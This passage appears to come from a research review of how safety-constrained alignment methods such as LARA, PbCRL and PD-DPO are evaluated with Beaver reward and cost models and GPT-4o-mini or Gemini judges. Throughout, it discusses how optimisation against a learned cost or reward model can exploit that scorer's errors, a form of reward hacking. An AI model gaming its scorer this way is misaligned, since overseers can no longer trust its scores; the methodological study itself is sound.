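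The gold design has the same limit as a simulated labeller. It can show how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but the gold model was trained on human data and has its own errors. A falling gold score shows that optimisation has gone too far by the experiment's own standard, but even when the score rises, people might still prefer the earlier answers.

### Scoring with a separate cost model

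Chittepu and colleagues compared methods using separate scorers, the Beaver unified reward and cost models. They call these models "gold", although a gold model in the original design labels the training data, and these did not label LARA's. Overlapping groups of researchers produced the data and the scorers, so both may reflect the same view of what counts as harmful. On 1,024 test prompts, the Beaver cost model rated answers chosen without a safety penalty as highly harmful and those chosen with LARA's weight as much less so. The Beaver cost model had no part in selecting the answers, so the improvement can't consist only of errors specific to LARA's own cost model.

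GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, barely differed. Its ratings of Llama-3.2-3B's Best-of-N answers, for example, stayed about the same whether the safety weight was 0, LARA's 0.6 or an excessive 2.0. To explain this, Chittepu and colleagues measured the correlation between each evaluator's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, which was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the Beaver models. They conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities into one, and recommend the Beaver models for checking safety constraints.

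This may be right, but the low correlation doesn't prove that the Beaver models are more accurate. GPT-4o-mini did rate answers as more harmless as the safety weight rose for three other methods, which guide the language model word by word, so it can detect at least some changes in safety. Either the changes from Best-of-N were too subtle for it, or the Beaver cost model overstated them. Human ratings of a few hundred of these answers would help decide which.

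The same issue affects the interpretation of PbCRL's test. Li and colleagues argue that helpfulness and harmlessness go together in language models, citing the fact that the agent trained only on reward won 60.7 per cent of Gemini's harmlessness comparisons. If Gemini also tends to merge the two qualities, a more helpful answer would win some of those comparisons without being safer.

PD-DPO depends much less on a cost model than LARA does. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. PD-DPO first does this with the helpfulness comparisons and then trains a second model on the harmlessness comparisons, with a weight $\lambda$ that balances the two. In the theoretical version, people set the weight. Several raters label each sampled answer as safe or unsafe, and if a share $z$ of them call it unsafe, its estimated cost is $\log\big(z/(1-z)\big)$.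 If two out of ten say "unsafe", the estimate is −1.39. If all ten say "safe", the formula gives minus infinity, so a practical version would need a lower limit.

Because human feedback during training is expensive, Du and colleagues either fixed the weight at 1, 2, 3 or 4 or let the Beaver unified cost model adjust it. They scored every version with an earlier cost model from the same project, Beaver v1.0. The adjusted version did significantly better than its starting point, the version with a fixed weight of 2. The unified model only sets the weight, while human comparisons determine which answers the language model learns to avoid. The language model therefore has much less room to exploit the cost model's errors than if the cost model ranked every answer. If both Beaver models underestimate the average harm, though, the weight will be too low and the scores won't show the error.

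The choice of scorer may also have affected the ranking. Beaver-v3 was trained with cost models from the same project as the scorer, and it did better than all versions of PD-DPO on the Safe RLHF project's test set. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods, PD-DPO did better than every other method, including Beaver-v3. Beaver-v3 may be stronger on the kind of prompt it was trained on, or the scorer may give better scores to answers that resemble its training data. A true cost would distinguish these explanations, but without one, new human judgements would be needed.
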